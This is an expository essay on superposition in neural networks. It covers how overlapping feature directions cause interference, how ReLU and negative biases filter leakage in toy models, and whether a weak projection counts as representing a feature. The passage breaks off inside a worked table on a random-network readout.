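# Interference between superposed features, and when a weak activation counts as representing something

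## How features leak into one another, and what is being asked

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "the text is in French". The network encodes each feature along a direction, and when features outnumber dimensions, these directions have to overlap. An active feature then produces small activations along the directions of absent features, which researchers call interference, or leakage. For engineers, interference is mostly an error to keep small, but it also raises a question about representation. If an English text produces a faint activation along the direction for French, does the network represent the text as being in French, faintly and wrongly, or does it not represent the text as French at all?

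### Activation vectors, feature directions and projections

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of $d$ numbers. That list is the activation vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. Most work on superposition assumes that every feature has its own direction in this space and that the activation vector is a sum: take the direction of each active feature, scale it by how strongly the feature is active, and add up the results. With $n$ features,

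$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n .$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (an arrow of length 1), and $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, which is zero when the feature is absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on a sum of this kind. The assumption behind it is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a useful approximation that does not hold everywhere. Shi and colleagues cite language-model features that lie along curves or spread over several dimensions, and describing one of these by a single direction is a simplification.

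The projection of $h$ on a feature direction is the dot product of the two: multiply them entry by entry and add. It is the obvious measure of how much of a feature the vector contains, and dot products are also what the weights of the next layer compute. Putting the sum for $h$ into the dot product gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The term $x_i$ is the signal, and everything after it is leakage from other active features. Each of those features contributes its own strength times the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If two arrows are at a right angle, the cosine is zero and neither feature leaks into the other.

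Suppose the direction for "the text is a legal contract" lies at 72 degrees to the direction for French, and the input is a contract in English. The contract feature is active at 1 and the French feature at 0, but the projection along the French direction is the cosine of 72 degrees, or about 0.31. A text that isn't a contract, with the French feature active at 0.31, would give the same projection, so we can't distinguish the two cases from this projection alone.

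The angle comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic report whose small model much of the later work adopts. The report trained networks to represent more features than they had dimensions, and in one arrangement that emerged, five feature directions formed a regular pentagon, spread evenly around a plane. When one feature is active at 1 and the rest are absent, the projections onto the other four directions are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. In the report's words, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the negative pair, but removing the positive pair also requires a negative bias.

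### Why the directions overlap

In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to one another. Another direction perpendicular to all of them would have no component along any of them, and so would have zero length. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features as directions, some of those directions must therefore overlap.

A short calculation, which Shi and colleagues take from classical frame theory, shows by how much. Write the overlap of every direction with every other in an $n$-by-$n$ table. Each direction overlaps with itself by 1, so the diagonal adds up to $n$. Because the directions all lie in $d$ dimensions, the table has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to $n$ as well. The squared entries of the table have the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues share $n$ equally, which makes it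 $n^2/d$. Take away the diagonal, and the squared overlaps between different features come to at least

$$\frac{n^2}{d} - n = \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

The pentagon meets this minimum exactly, at 7.5. Dividing the minimum by the number of off-diagonal entries, $n(n-1)$, and taking the square root gives a lower bound on the largest overlap, $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$, known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.03, so at least one pair of features must overlap by that much or more, however the model is trained.

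But an overlap of 0.03 is small. The scheme is attractive because, if a network can tolerate overlaps of some fixed small size, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Overlap between feature directions is different from a neuron responding to several features, though the two are easy to confuse. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature leaks into the other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions rather than the neurons, and they also require that some decoder can recover the features to within a stated tolerance.

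### What sparsity does

A feature leaks into others only when it is active. Sparsity means that only a few features, $k$ of the $n$, are active on any one input. Most texts, for example, are not contracts, do not mention dogs and are not in French. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that superposition relies on there being far fewer active features than dimensions, and far fewer dimensions than features.

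If every overlap is about 0.03 in size and ten features are active at 1, the leakage onto an absent feature is at most about 0.3. It is typically nearer 0.1 (the square root of ten, times 0.03), because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With a thousand features active, the typical leakage rises to about 0.95, so a projection of 1 along the French direction would be very weak evidence of French.

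Sparsity can also remove ambiguity about which features produced a vector, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate with colours. Suppose red, green and blue are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. If every mixture is possible, the vector doesn't determine which colour produced it. If at most two of the three colours ever occur together, salmon is ruled out and only dark red remains. Resolving the ambiguity therefore requires knowing which mixtures occur, which nobody could learn from the vector alone.

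### Vehicle, content and tokening

Everything described so far is geometry. Whether any of it counts as representation is a separate question, and philosophers of mind have terms for discussing it.

A vehicle is the physical or mathematical state that carries a content, and the content is what the state is about. In an example from Iwan Williams's *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the lines on a map are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams objects that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a part of the network and sometimes a dog's head in a picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the vehicle's function is to encode the content and so to drive appropriate behaviour. In the running example, the content is that the text is in French, and the candidate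 vehicle is the activation along the French direction.

To token a content is to currently have an internal state that carries it, not just the ability to have one. For example, someone who knows what a horse is can think about horses at any time, but tokens the content only while thinking about them.

A state that represents something can be mistaken on a particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, a zebra in the mist or a cow on a dark night triggers a state that means *horse*. The state still means *horse*, so it is mistaken. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, ties the robust notion of representation to the possibility of this kind of error. Carrying information is a weaker condition. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, and a projection of 0.31 along the French direction may similarly carry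 information about contracts without representing anything about them.

Much of the philosophical work goes into explaining why the state caused by the zebra means *horse* and not *horse or zebra*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses this puzzle as the disjunction problem. Leakage looks similar, because a direction whose content is French responds to a text that is not French, but it raises a further question. In the zebra case, we assume that a token occurred and ask what it means. With the English contract, we could solve the disjunction problem, agree on what the French direction means, and still not know whether the network has tokened that content. If it has, it has misrepresented the text, and if it hasn't, the response is noise and there is no error.

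Part of the trouble is that projections vary continuously, while many contents don't seem to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a thought cannot be more or less about Elvis. Some features are graded, and a projection of 0.31 on "the review is positive" might mean that the review is mildly positive. It is much less clear what 0.31 could mean for a French feature. It could mean low confidence that the text is in French, but an English contract gives no grounds for even low confidence.

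Some features overlap because they are related, not just because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental from structural interference and points to evidence that networks arrange related features in meaningful shapes. In its stylised example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails lie along a separate line. If the French direction overlapped with the direction for "the text mentions Paris", a weak projection onto the French direction might carry some information about the language of the text, so it would be hasty to dismiss it as noise.

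### Three questions in one word

Researchers ask at least three different things when they ask whether a network "represents" a feature.

One question is whether the network has a direction for the feature at all. The answer depends only on the network's weights, so a network can have a direction for French even when the input is Portuguese or the network isn't running. When Elhage and colleagues say that their toy model represents a feature, they mean that the feature's weight vector, before it is rescaled to length 1, is long enough to matter. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) likewise uses the lengths of the weight vectors to compute an effective number of "represented features". Once that number exceeds the number of dimensions, features overlap.

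Whether the network tokens a feature's content, meaning that it represents that content on a particular input, is a fact about activations and changes from one input to the next. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates this from facts about weights by using one symbol for the vector that encodes a feature and another for how strongly the feature's pattern is present in a given input. That strength is the $x_i$ in the sum above. Later layers receive only the activation vector, in which $x_i$ is mixed with leakage. The word "interference" can also refer to either weights or activations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses it for the overlap between two directions, which exists whether or not either feature is active, whereas leakage is the effect of that overlap on a particular input.

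Whether a researcher can detect a feature depends on the method used. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them, for instance with a linear probe (a classifier fitted to the activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few feature directions). Shi and colleagues give an example in which the linear probe is at fault. Two on-off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions along it, so the activation is $x_1 - x_2$. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. Applying one ReLU to the activation and another to its negative recovers both features exactly, except on inputs where both are active and cancel. A researcher who used only the linear probe could easily conclude that the network represents the two features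 badly.

Instruments can also err in the other direction, as when a probe picks up a property that the network never uses. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, with decodability near the bottom and causal use higher up. They also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from a random start scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

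Leakage raises the question about tokening, in this case whether an activation of 0.31 along the French direction on an English contract counts as representing French. The other two questions bear on it, since a network must have a French direction for anything to leak along it, and without instruments there would be no evidence either way. But neither a long weight vector nor a successful probe is enough to answer the tokening question.

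Proposals differ on whether there is a cutoff, a projection value above which the network represents the feature, and on what would set it. On the most liberal view, every projection counts, so the network represents French to degree 0.31. On the strictest view, no projection counts, whatever its size. A third view counts a projection when a later component takes it as input and behaves differently because of it. A fourth, statistical view counts a projection when it stands out from the values that leakage alone tends to produce along that direction. A fifth view considers the whole activation vector rather than single projections, and counts a feature as present when the best account of that vector includes it. For the English contract, this view would leave French out, because the contract direction already accounts for the whole vector.

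## How a ReLU and a negative bias remove leakage in toy models

A toy network often turns a projection of 0.31 along the French direction into zero. In the model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, the network adds a negative bias to each projection and then applies a ReLU. This sets most leakage to zero, but it also removes some weak, genuine signals. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can calculate exactly what these steps remove.

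### The model

The network compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature, and $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Elhage and colleagues generate the inputs at random. Each feature is absent ($x_i = 0$) with probability $S$, and otherwise its strength is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On average, $k = (1-S)n$ features are active at once. The network computes

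$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, with only $d$ entries, and $x'$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Column $i$ of the weight matrix $W$, written $W_i$, points along the direction of feature $i$, but it can have any length. The network uses the same columns to write features into $h$ and to read them out again, so output $i$ is

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

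This is the earlier sum of signal and leakage, with the column lengths restored, a bias added, and a ReLU applied to the result.

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss, which is the average over inputs of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$. The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which determines how much an error on that feature adds to the loss. Because the researchers define the features, they know which ones are present in each input and don't have to estimate them with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

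### Why a linear network gains nothing from overlap

Without the ReLU, the network has no use for superposition. Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result on linear networks, which gives the loss for normally distributed inputs as roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as more features get a column of length 1. The second sum penalizes interference from positive and negative overlaps equally.

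If all features are equally important, the expression is the squared difference between $W^{T}W$ and the identity matrix, which would give perfect reconstruction. Since $W^{T}W$ has rank at most $d$, the difference can't be smaller than $n - d$. For five features in a plane, the minimum is 3. The network can reach it by giving two features perpendicular columns and ignoring the other three, each of which adds 1 to the total. A pentagon with columns of length 1 gives a total of 7.5, all of it from interference. Shrinking its columns to a squared length of 0.4 lowers the total to 3, which only matches the two-feature solution. If some features matter more than others, the network does best by storing the $d$ most important ones and dropping the rest.

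### Filtering when one feature is active

The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative interference differently. To see how, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by the number of active features:

$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1}L_1 + S^n L_0 .$$

$L_1$ collects the errors on inputs with one active feature, $L_2$ the errors on inputs with two, and so on. The pentagon emerged in a network with five features, each active 5% of the time. In that case 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain more. The sparser the features, the more $L_1$ and $L_0$ dominate. $L_0$ is simply a penalty on positive biases, because a positive bias produces an output when nothing is there. That leaves $L_1$. For a feature active at full strength, it is

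$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2 .$$

The second sum is again interference, but now with a ReLU inside it. If the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU returns zero, which is the right answer for an absent feature. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. When two are active, a negative contribution lowers the reading of a feature that is present.

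The simplest way to exploit this is to put two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions. Each pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. But in $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart (four in a plane), so a network that stores more than $2d$ features must have some positive overlaps.

A negative bias lets the ReLU remove leakage from positive overlaps too, provided they are small. If $W_i \cdot W_j = 0.2$ and $b_j = -0.2$, the leakage from feature $i$ never gets above zero at output $j$, so the ReLU removes it just as it removes negative interference. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions on increasingly sparse data, the first overlaps were opposite pairs among the less important features. Positive interference and negative biases appeared only at high sparsity, when the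 network had packed in more features.

### The pentagon, worked through

Suppose that the contract feature and the French feature are neighbours in the pentagon, 72 degrees apart, and that all five columns have the same squared length $r$ and all five outputs have the same bias $b$. An English contract activates only the contract feature, at 1. Before the ReLU, the contract output is $r + b$. The outputs for the French feature and the contract feature's other neighbour are both $0.309r + b$, and the remaining two are $-0.809r + b$.

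We can choose $r$ and $b$ so that the leakage exactly disappears and the contract feature still reads 1:

$$0.309r + b = 0, \qquad r + b = 1 .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.691r = 1$, so $r = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. The columns have to be longer than 1, about 1.20, to make up for what the bias takes away. (Elhage and colleagues print a different relation between length and bias, which would make the columns shorter than 1 if the bias is negative. The condition $r + b = 1$ gives $r = 1 - b$.)

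With these values the network reconstructs the English contract perfectly. Now give it a text in which French is the only active feature, at strength $x$. The French output is

$$\text{ReLU}(1.447x - 0.447).$$

At full strength the output is 1, as intended, but it falls to 0.71 at strength 0.8 and to 0.28 at 0.5. At 0.309 or below, the output is zero, so the filter erases a feature that is present. Since strengths are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this happens 31% of the time that French is active.

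The two figures of 0.309 match because a full-strength contract and a French text at strength 0.309 have the same projection along the French direction. A bias that removes all of the contract's projection therefore also removes all of the French text's.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse filters of this kind for larger networks. They ask when the outputs are nonzero for exactly the active features, without requiring the output values to be correct. The bias lowers every output, so in their worked example they multiply the surviving outputs by 7/3 to approximately restore the right strengths. Features must still exceed some minimum strength, because a fixed negative bias erases any feature that is active weakly enough.

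The ReLU removes the feature from the output but not from the activation vector. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies toy models in which the bias keeps a feature's output near zero even though the feature still raises its score, the sum inside the ReLU. Making the bias less negative brings the feature back only partly. Any bias adds the same amount to every input's score, so changing it can reveal differences that the ReLU had flattened to zero, but it can't change which input scores higher. A cutoff can separate inputs that contain the feature from those that don't only if every input with the feature scores higher than every input without it, and interference from other features often prevents this. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the score failed the paper's control tests. When scores are negative, a stronger feature moves the score closer to zero, which makes its absolute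 value smaller.

### What training would choose

A negative bias that exactly cancels leakage from a full-strength neighbour is easy to calculate, but it doesn't minimise the loss. The loss averages over all feature strengths between 0 and 1, and across that range such a bias adds more error than it removes.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when every input has one active feature. Minimising this loss for the regular pentagon gives a squared length of about 1.37 and a bias of about −0.28. The table compares this pentagon with the one just worked out and with a pentagon that has no bias. The last column gives the average error, scaled so that ignoring the feature gives 1.

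| Pentagon | Squared length | Bias | Output for a feature at strength 1 | Output of its absent neighbours | Strength at or below which a feature is erased | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | none | 0.19 |
| Exact cancellation | 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.095 |
| Lowest average error | 1.37 | −0.28 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.047 |

The best pentagon has half the average error of the one that cancels leakage exactly. It lets some leakage through whenever the neighbouring feature's strength is above about two thirds. It also outputs 1.09 for a full-strength feature, an overshoot that partly makes up for outputs that are too low for weaker features. In exchange, it erases a genuine feature only when that feature's strength is below about 0.21.

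In this best pentagon, the filter no longer erases the two cases it can't distinguish. The output for French is 0.14 on the English contract, which is a false alarm, and also 0.14 on a text where French is active at 0.309, which is an underestimate. Minimizing the loss has traded off these two errors.

### Many features at once

One can list every overlap between five features, but when there are thousands of features and many are active, the leakage onto any one output is a sum of many small contributions, and its exact make-up no longer matters.

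Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the toy model in this regime for equally frequent and equally important features. Their version has separate weights for writing and reading, but training led to a very uniform solution. In one network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the weight from every feature to its own output was close to 1.29, every bias was close to −0.18, and the remaining weights looked like random noise around zero. A full-strength feature with no leakage would therefore produce an output of 1.11, overshooting 1 much as the best pentagon does.

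The combined leakage approaches a normal distribution as the number of features grows. Cowsik and colleagues checked that no small group of weights dominates the sum, which is the condition for this to happen. The variance follows from the squared overlaps, which average at least about $1/d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Each of the $k$ active features contributes its squared strength times a squared overlap, so

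$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{k}{d}\,\langle v^2 \rangle ,$$

where $\langle v^2 \rangle$ is the average squared strength of an active feature. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 it is 1/3. With ten features active at strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions, $\sigma$ is 0.1, the same as the rough estimate in the previous section. To halve the typical leakage, a network needs four times as many dimensions.

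The input fully determines this leakage, but it still acts as noise because each output receives only the sum of signal and leakage and can't separate the two. Cowsik and colleagues conclude more generally that complicated but deterministic correlations act like noise when the decoder has too little computing power to account for them. On this account, whether leakage is noise depends partly on the component that reads it. A more powerful decoder with access to the whole activation vector could remove some of the leakage that a single output can't.

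*Emergent phases of superposition* uses the same variance formula and also tests whether the leakage is normally distributed. A normal distribution fits well when $d$ is small compared with $n$. In wider networks, the leakage becomes lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a normal distribution would have. The geometry fixes the minimum variance, so once training reaches it, the error can fall further only if the shape of the distribution changes. Large positive leakage gets past the negative bias and ReLU, so training moves some of it to the negative side, where the ReLU removes it.

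### How the bias follows the noise

The best bias balances errors on absent features against errors on present ones. A more negative bias stops more leakage, but it also lowers the reading of every feature that is present. Absent features outnumber active ones by about $n/k$ to 1, so the balance favours a strict filter. In the limit of many features, wide layers and high sparsity, *Emergent phases of superposition* finds

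$$b \approx -\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n/k)} .$$

Cowsik and colleagues derive the same dependence on noise and sparsity with a different calculation. The bias is proportional to the typical leakage, so twice as much noise requires a bias twice as negative. The bias depends on sparsity only through the square root of a logarithm, because large values are so rare in a normal distribution that a slightly more negative bias removes most of them.

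For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with ten active on average and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formula puts the bias at 3.7 standard deviations below zero. This is an overestimate because the formula holds only when $n/k$ is extremely large. Solving the paper's underlying equation numerically gives about 2.8 standard deviations, or a bias of about −0.3. After allowing for the longer columns, the filter erases features weaker than about a quarter of the average strength. The bias is chosen to minimise squared error, not to keep false alarms below a given rate.

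Replacing the ReLU with another function would not help much. Cowsik and colleagues prove that any function applied to each output separately, or any rule that only selects which outputs to keep, improves the loss by at most a constant factor, up to logarithmic factors. They also report that most of the remaining error in this regime comes from misestimating the strengths of the features, not from mistakes about which features are present.

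### Features that get no direction

If the layer is too narrow for the number of active features, the network does better to drop some features completely. *Emergent phases of superposition* compares the two options. Leaving a feature out costs the same whatever the width of the layer. Storing it causes leakage, and that cost grows with $k$ and shrinks with $d$. The two costs become comparable when

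$$d \sim k \log(n/k).$$

Above this critical width, every feature gets a column of similar length, which the paper calls full representation. Below it, some columns have a length of about 1 and others have a length close to 0, even though the features are statistically identical. The paper calls this partial representation. Superposition occurs both above and below the critical width, since the network always stores more features than it has dimensions.

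For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the formula gives a critical width of about 265 dimensions. In the trained networks, every feature had a column of appreciable length at 350 dimensions and above. A more exact version of the formula implies that the critical width rises when strengths vary more, but in the experiments it fell. A numerical solution of the full theory correctly predicts this decrease.

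If French is one of the dropped features, it has no direction along which an activation of 0.31 could arise. Which features a network drops depends on their frequency as well as the network's width, with rare features the last to get a direction. It can also depend on how long the network has trained. Chen and colleagues found that training tends to settle near one polygon for a while and then drop abruptly to another with a lower loss. With six features in a plane, a pentagon that leaves one out has a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon that includes all six has a loss of 0.048.

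Among the features that get a direction, more frequent ones take up more of the available space, receive less leakage and have a less negative bias. The same weak activation might therefore pass through the ReLU for a common feature but be set to zero for a rare one in the same layer.

A negative bias isn't always a sign of filtering, however. The best output for a dropped feature is a small positive constant equal to the feature's average strength, but the trained networks usually had negative biases for these features. Once such a bias falls below zero, the output is zero on every input, so training receives no signal that would push the bias back up.

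### Shrinking signals instead of cutting them off

A network without biases can limit leakage by slightly underestimating every feature. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons and no biases to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise took a value between −1 and 1, so about two inputs were active at once. The task requires computation as well as storage because the network has to apply 100 ReLUs with only 50 neurons.

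The network assigned each input a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the groups of 10 to 12 inputs. An active input strongly excited its own group and very slightly inhibited the other neurons, whose ReLUs then returned zero. This stopped leakage through neurons outside the group, but not through neurons the group shared with other groups. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's group of the same size, the strongest output was always the second input's, so the choice of neurons determined which feature came out, not how strongly each one fired.

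When a single input was active and positive, its output rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because scaling down every output also scales down the leakage onto the absent features, which are far more numerous. They don't test this explanation by intervening on the network, but the same trade-off also appears in the pentagon. With no bias and columns of length 1, the average error is 0.191. Shortening the columns to a squared length of 0.84 lowers it to 0.160, because the reduction in leakage outweighs the loss of signal.

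Shrinking weakens a feature's signal proportionally but never erases it. At a slope of 0.81, a feature at strength 0.2 comes out at about 0.16. The leakage through shared neurons also weakens without disappearing. This network's outputs therefore have no cutoff between a weak feature and an absent one, whereas the bias in the pentagon creates a sharp one.

### What the filter optimises

In all of these models, training sets the filter to make the average reconstruction error small on the training data. The filter erases weak features when doing so adds less error, on average, than letting through the leakage that looks like them. Any change in what makes up that average will move the cutoff.

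The best bias depends on how strongly the features activate. Suppose that each feature is either absent or active at exactly 1, as may be reasonable for "the text is in French". With one feature active at a time, the pentagon with a bias of −0.447 then has no error, because the bias stops all the leakage and the weak features it would erase never occur. The less strict bias of −0.28 is now the worse choice, even though the geometry is the same. Longer columns can undo the effect of the bias exactly if every active feature has the same strength, but no single length is right for all of them if strengths vary. This is also why the loss in the large-scale theory is proportional to the variance of the strengths.

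The measure of error also affects what the network learns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the usual square. With the square, the same network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error evenly over all 100 features. A loss that counted only the active features would affect the toy model more drastically, because leakage onto absent features would not add to the loss and training would not push the network to filter it out.

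So far the features have been independent, but in real data they often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines a model whose features are words, including "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only active word, the model reconstructs it at just 0.2. Related words raise that value, and interference brought the reconstruction closer to the correct value of 1 in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". Some of this interference is therefore useful evidence that the word is present. When the related words occur without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias prevent a false positive, but they also make the reconstruction weaker when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

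A network trained in this way can give a low activation for a word even when it is plainly present, because it appears with words it rarely appears with. The cutoff helps reduce average error over many inputs, but it can be wrong on a particular input because it treats a weak activation the same way whether it comes from the feature itself or from neighbouring features.

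## Two answers that need no cutoff: every projection counts, or none does

In the toy models, the position of the cutoff depends partly on the training loss. It would be odd if the choice of loss determined whether a network represents an English contract as being in French. Two views avoid this problem by having no cutoff. On the liberal view, a projection of 0.05 along the French direction represents French a little. On the strict view, no projection along that direction represents French, whether it is 0.05 or 1.

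### The case for counting every projection

In the linear picture, a feature's strength is a length along its direction, which varies continuously. A vector with French at strength 0.05 differs from one with French at strength 1 only in how far it extends along the French direction. Nothing changes in kind anywhere between 0 and 1, so any cutoff would be the researcher's choice.

The squared-error loss in the toy models fits this view. If a model outputs 0.14 for an absent feature, the loss counts that output as an estimate that is wrong by 0.14. There is no cutoff below which an output stops counting as an estimate.

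Even so, the liberal view is mainly a working convention, not a worked-out theory of content. Interpretability researchers treat the projection as an approximate reading of a feature's strength because it is easy to compute and, when overlaps are small, fairly accurate. They can do this without claiming that the network slightly represents every absent feature. For example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats features as either on or off and requires only that a readout come within some small error of 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.05 would count as a slightly inaccurate zero.

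Anyone defending the view as a theory has to distinguish representing a small amount of something from representing it to a small degree. A thermometer that reads 5 degrees fully represents a low temperature rather than slightly representing a high one. The liberal view is more plausible if feature directions work the same way, with each always giving a reading that represents how strongly the feature is present. A reading of zero then represents the feature's absence. On this account, the English contract's projection of 0.31 along the French direction is a reading that is too high, like that of a room thermometer placed near a radiator.

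### Three things a small number could mean

Whether the comparison works depends on what a low reading is a reading of. Suppose that the projection along some feature direction is 0.05.

The property may be weakly present, as when a lukewarm review has a projection of 0.05 on the direction for "the review is positive". The thermometer comparison fits this case well.

Or the number may reflect low confidence, even about a property that doesn't come in degrees. A text consisting only of the word "menu" could be French or English, so an earlier part of the network might write the French feature at a low strength. A reading of 0.05 would then be accurate if about one in twenty texts with that reading were in French.

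The number may also be leakage, in which case 0.05 is either a wrong reading of French or no reading of French at all.

A single projection of 0.05 could arise in any of these ways, and its size doesn't settle which. It is especially tempting to take a small projection for low confidence, so it helps to work out what confidence a projection would justify. Suppose that 1% of texts are in French, that the French feature is always at strength 1 when it is present, and that leakage follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds of French by

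$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{0.02}\right),$$

where $p$ is the projection. At $p = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{-45}$, so the odds of French fall by a factor of more than $10^{19}$. A projection of 0.5 leaves the probability at 1%, one of 0.55 raises it to 60%, and one of 0.6 raises it to 99.6%. In this example, anyone who took 0.05 to mean "5% likely to be French" would be badly mistaken, because such a projection is overwhelming evidence that the text is not in French.

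On the liberal view, the projection alone is therefore not enough to interpret a small value. For a graded feature like sentiment, a small value can mean that the network represents a small amount of it. For an on-off feature like French, a defender of the view needs either evidence that activation strength encodes the network's confidence or an account of what it means to represent French to degree 0.05.

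### How much the network would represent at once

The liberal view also implies that a network represents almost everything it can represent, all the time. In the earlier example, 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, with their directions spread as evenly as possible, and ten features are active at strength 1. The leakage onto each absent feature is typically a little under 0.1. Almost none of these projections are exactly zero, so practically all of the 9,990 absent features would count as slightly represented. About 6,000 of them would have projections of at least 0.05 in size.

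These errors are individually small but large in total. The squared projections sum to about 10 for the ten active features and about 90 for the absent ones. If each projection represents its feature in proportion to its size, then by this measure most of what the network represents on any input is false.

Constant slight error isn't absurd in itself, and a defender can point out that it is normal for a measuring instrument. A map with a small distortion puts every town in slightly the wrong place, but it is still a map of those towns. This is a fair defense for graded features. But the towns on the map exist, whereas the liberal view would have the network represent thousands of properties that the text lacks. It would also nearly erase the difference between having a direction for French and representing French on a particular input. On the same principle, a person who knows what a horse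 is would always be thinking about horses slightly.

It is also unclear what the pentagon's projection of −0.81 represents if 0.31 represents French a little. For sentiment, a negative number could mean that the review is negative, but a text can't be less French than one with no French in it. The defender could say that negative projections represent nothing, but that amounts to a cutoff at zero. They could avoid the cutoff by counting −0.81 as a very inaccurate reading of zero, but then the projection that points away from French has a larger error than the 0.31 that points toward it.

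Finally, the readings can't vary independently, unlike those of 10,000 separate thermometers. A vector in 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 independent components, so once we know its projections on 1,000 linearly independent feature directions, we can calculate the other 9,000. Sparsity still makes the readings informative, but it doesn't explain why only these 10,000 directions count as gauges, since we can take a projection along any direction. A natural suggestion is that a direction counts if a feature can be read from it accurately.

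### What can be read from a random network

Hänni and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this suggestion hard to accept. They consider a single layer of ReLU neurons whose inputs are on-off features, only a few of which are on at once. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the biases are zero, and the network is untrained. If the layer is wide enough, then almost certainly every pair of input features has a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs that is close to 1 when both features are on and close to 0 otherwise, so a linear readout recovers the AND of every pair.

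A simplified version shows why. Suppose each weight is +1 or −1, and consider the features "French" and "contract". There are four kinds of neuron, depending on the signs of their weights from these two features. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest.

| Weight from French, weight from contract | Output if both are on | Output if only French is on | Output if only contract is on | Sign in the readout |
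|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | + |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | − |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Readout total | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

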